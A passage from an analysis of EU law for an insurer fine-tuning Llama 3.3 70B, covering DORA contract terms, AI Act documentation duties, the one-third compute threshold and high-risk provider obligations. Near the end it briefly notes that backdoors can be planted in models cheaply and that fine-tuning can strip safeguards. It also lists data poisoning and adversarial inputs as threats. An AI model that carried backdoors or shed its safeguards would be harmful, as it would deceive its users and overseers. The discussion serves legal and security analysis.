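The terms are much stronger if the service supports a "critical or important" function, one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor then have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The provider must take part in certain security tests. It must also keep the service running for an adequate transition period when the firm leaves, so three months' notice of a model's retirement might not be enough.

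A tool that drafts letters for employees to check probably doesn't support a critical function in this sense, since the employees could write the letters themselves for a few weeks. If the insurer sends the letters automatically and no longer employs anyone who could write them, the tool may support a critical function. The insurer has to classify the tool before signing, because the classification determines which contract it needs.

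The "unrestricted" right to audit has an exception where an audit would affect other customers' rights. The two sides may then agree on another form of assurance, such as a report by an auditor who reads the shared machine's logs in confidence. Financial firms may also share the cost of an audit or use certificates. For critical functions, however, DORA's detailed rules don't let them rely indefinitely on certificates and audit reports alone, even if the provider gets a clean SOC 2 report every year.

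DORA puts the duty to include these terms on the financial firm. A provider that refuses them hasn't necessarily broken the law, but the insurer can't lawfully buy the service from it. A large provider with many financial customers has good reason to agree, because refusing could lose it their business. Supervisors can also examine the most important suppliers directly. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

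### What the AI Act makes developers disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. An insurer is owed this documentation if it builds its own drafting tool on such a model, but not if it subscribes to a finished application, because then it is only a deployer.

*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, reproduces the annex that lists the minimum contents. These include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats and license, as well as the type and origin of its training data. Security test results aren't on the list. The developer records its evaluations in a separate file, which the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose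 models) and national authorities can request.

The insurer has one argument for more information, which is that the documents must also give it a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". If a developer knows that its model loses many of its safeguards after ordinary fine-tuning, that is surely a limitation. The developer could reply that the details are a trade secret, which the article protects.

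Models under a free and open-source license are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in 2024, so any documents it owes for that model aren't due until August 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission enforces the duties of model providers, including with fines, from August 2, 2026.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them against attacks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The incident reports don't go to customers. These rules are meant to stop a dangerous model from being stolen or misused. They may make the machines safer for everyone who uses them, but the duty to protect doesn't cover a storage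 bucket of claims letters, which is neither the model nor its infrastructure.

Article 15 addresses the insurer's concerns more directly, requiring high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the provider must guard against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that could lower it.

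This declared level is the closest the AI Act comes to giving a customer a test result. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) notes that, among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products. A customer whose provider relies on that Act should ask whether anyone considered poisoning.

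If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system and, where applicable, inform deployers. This duty may be more useful to a customer than the instructions, since it covers problems found after the sale.

### A third of the original computing

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, fine-tuning is very unlikely to make the insurer the provider of a new general-purpose model, with all the duties of Article 53. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

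A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, about two to run the model forward and four to work out the adjustments. The insurer's job processes 60 million tokens, so it takes

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (60 \times 10^6) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. For a base model trained with $10^{25}$, the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, some 130,000 times more. The estimate is also a little high for an adapter, because most of the weights stay frozen.

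For Llama 3.3 70B, the model's size cancels out, so only the number of tokens matters. Meta says it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. The insurer would need to train on more than 5 trillion, or 10 billion letters of 500 tokens each.

A customer often can't find out how much computing went into training a closed model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for deciding whether fine-tuning such a model makes the customer a provider. The threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP otherwise. Even the lower threshold is about 1,300 times the computing that the insurer's fine-tuning job takes.

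The rule applies only to outsiders who modify a model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), any later change the original developer makes to its model, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when another company runs the fine-tuning on the customer's instructions, but at this scale the answer makes no difference.

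A company that heavily modifies a model may still have a provider's duties even if it uses the model only internally. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), such a model counts as placed on the market if its use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A company whose changes did make it a provider would have to document only those changes and the new training data.

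The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act, and the guidelines aren't legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The July 2026 amendments didn't change the guidelines or the $10^{25}$ threshold, but a review of compute thresholds was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A company near the threshold therefore has reason to check for changes. The insurer would still be well below the threshold if it were cut a thousandfold.

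### How a new use can make the insurer a provider

The insurer can become the provider of a high-risk *system* without any further training. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Drafting claims letters isn't on the list, but the system would become high-risk if the insurer started using the same tuned model to estimate what each applicant for health cover will cost.

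If the insurer had bought a finished drafting application, Article 25 would make the insurer the provider because it changed the application's purpose. If the insurer built the tool itself, it was already the provider under the ordinary definition, and the new purpose makes the high-risk duties apply. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it.

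The Act exempts some listed uses that don't pose a significant risk, such as a narrow procedural task. The insurer couldn't use this exemption for pricing, because it never applies to systems that profile individuals. A different entry in Annex III matters more for a public body. It covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or that help to reduce or revoke them. A tool that drafts benefit letters could come under this entry if it gradually began to suggest decisions.

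From December 2, 2027, the insurer would have to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, meet Article 15, write technical documentation and keep it for 10 years, and register the system. It would also have to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. A system already in service by then is exempt from most of these duties until its design changes significantly. The Act doesn't make clear whether retraining an adapter on new letters is such a change. Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

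The insurer couldn't meet these duties without help, because it has no access to the base model's internals. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

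The Digital Omnibus on AI strengthened a related duty in Article 25(2). When a customer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Breaking either duty can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

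A provider can avoid the duty in Article 25(2) by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and most have an obvious reason to do so. The insurer should check the provider's terms for this statement before starting a pricing project, and get the written agreement before training anything. For a letter-drafting tool, the insurer should state in writing that nobody may use it for pricing, so that an analyst doesn't change the company's legal position by using it that way.

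### What the customer still can't demand

None of these laws entitles a customer to a model's weights. Even an official assessment body can examine a high-risk system's trained model only after it has exhausted other reasonable means, and it must give reasons. The insurer also can't demand the full results of a developer's attack tests, which belong in the file for the AI Office.

No article specifically requires a provider to test the insurer's adapter for leaked phone numbers, provide a hardware attestation, or prove that it made all three training passes. The insurer might get some leak tests through the GDPR by arguing that it needs them to show that the provider's security fits the risk. That argument is reasonable, but requiring the tests in the contract would be much quicker than a dispute.

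### Are the duties too weak or too heavy?

People who find the AI Act too weak can point out that it leaves much to the companies themselves. Providers assess most of their own listed high-risk systems, and customers have no access to the file supporting the declared level of security. Enforcement has also been gentle so far. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026.

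The amount of computing used is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Planting a backdoor, as Qi and colleagues did, can take a tiny fraction of the computing used in the insurer's job. The guidelines' underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, which might cover some harmful modifications that use little computing, but in practice most companies will only calculate how much computing they used.

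The opposite complaint is that the Act demands more than companies can deliver. Parliament and the Council accepted part of it when they postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months. They said the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission defends the high compute threshold on similar grounds, arguing that a lower one would burden many companies that make only minor changes. An insurer that fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 letters cannot document how Meta built it.

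I think the critics on both sides are partly right, because the Act requires a lot of paperwork but gives customers little they can check. A small insurer that becomes a provider may spend months on documentation and still not know whether a stranger's request can reach its adapter. More documents wouldn't help it much. A better rule would require developers of the most capable models to give business customers a summary of the security tests they already have to document for the AI Office. Developers could leave out details that would help an attacker, and they would have little extra work because they have already run the tests.
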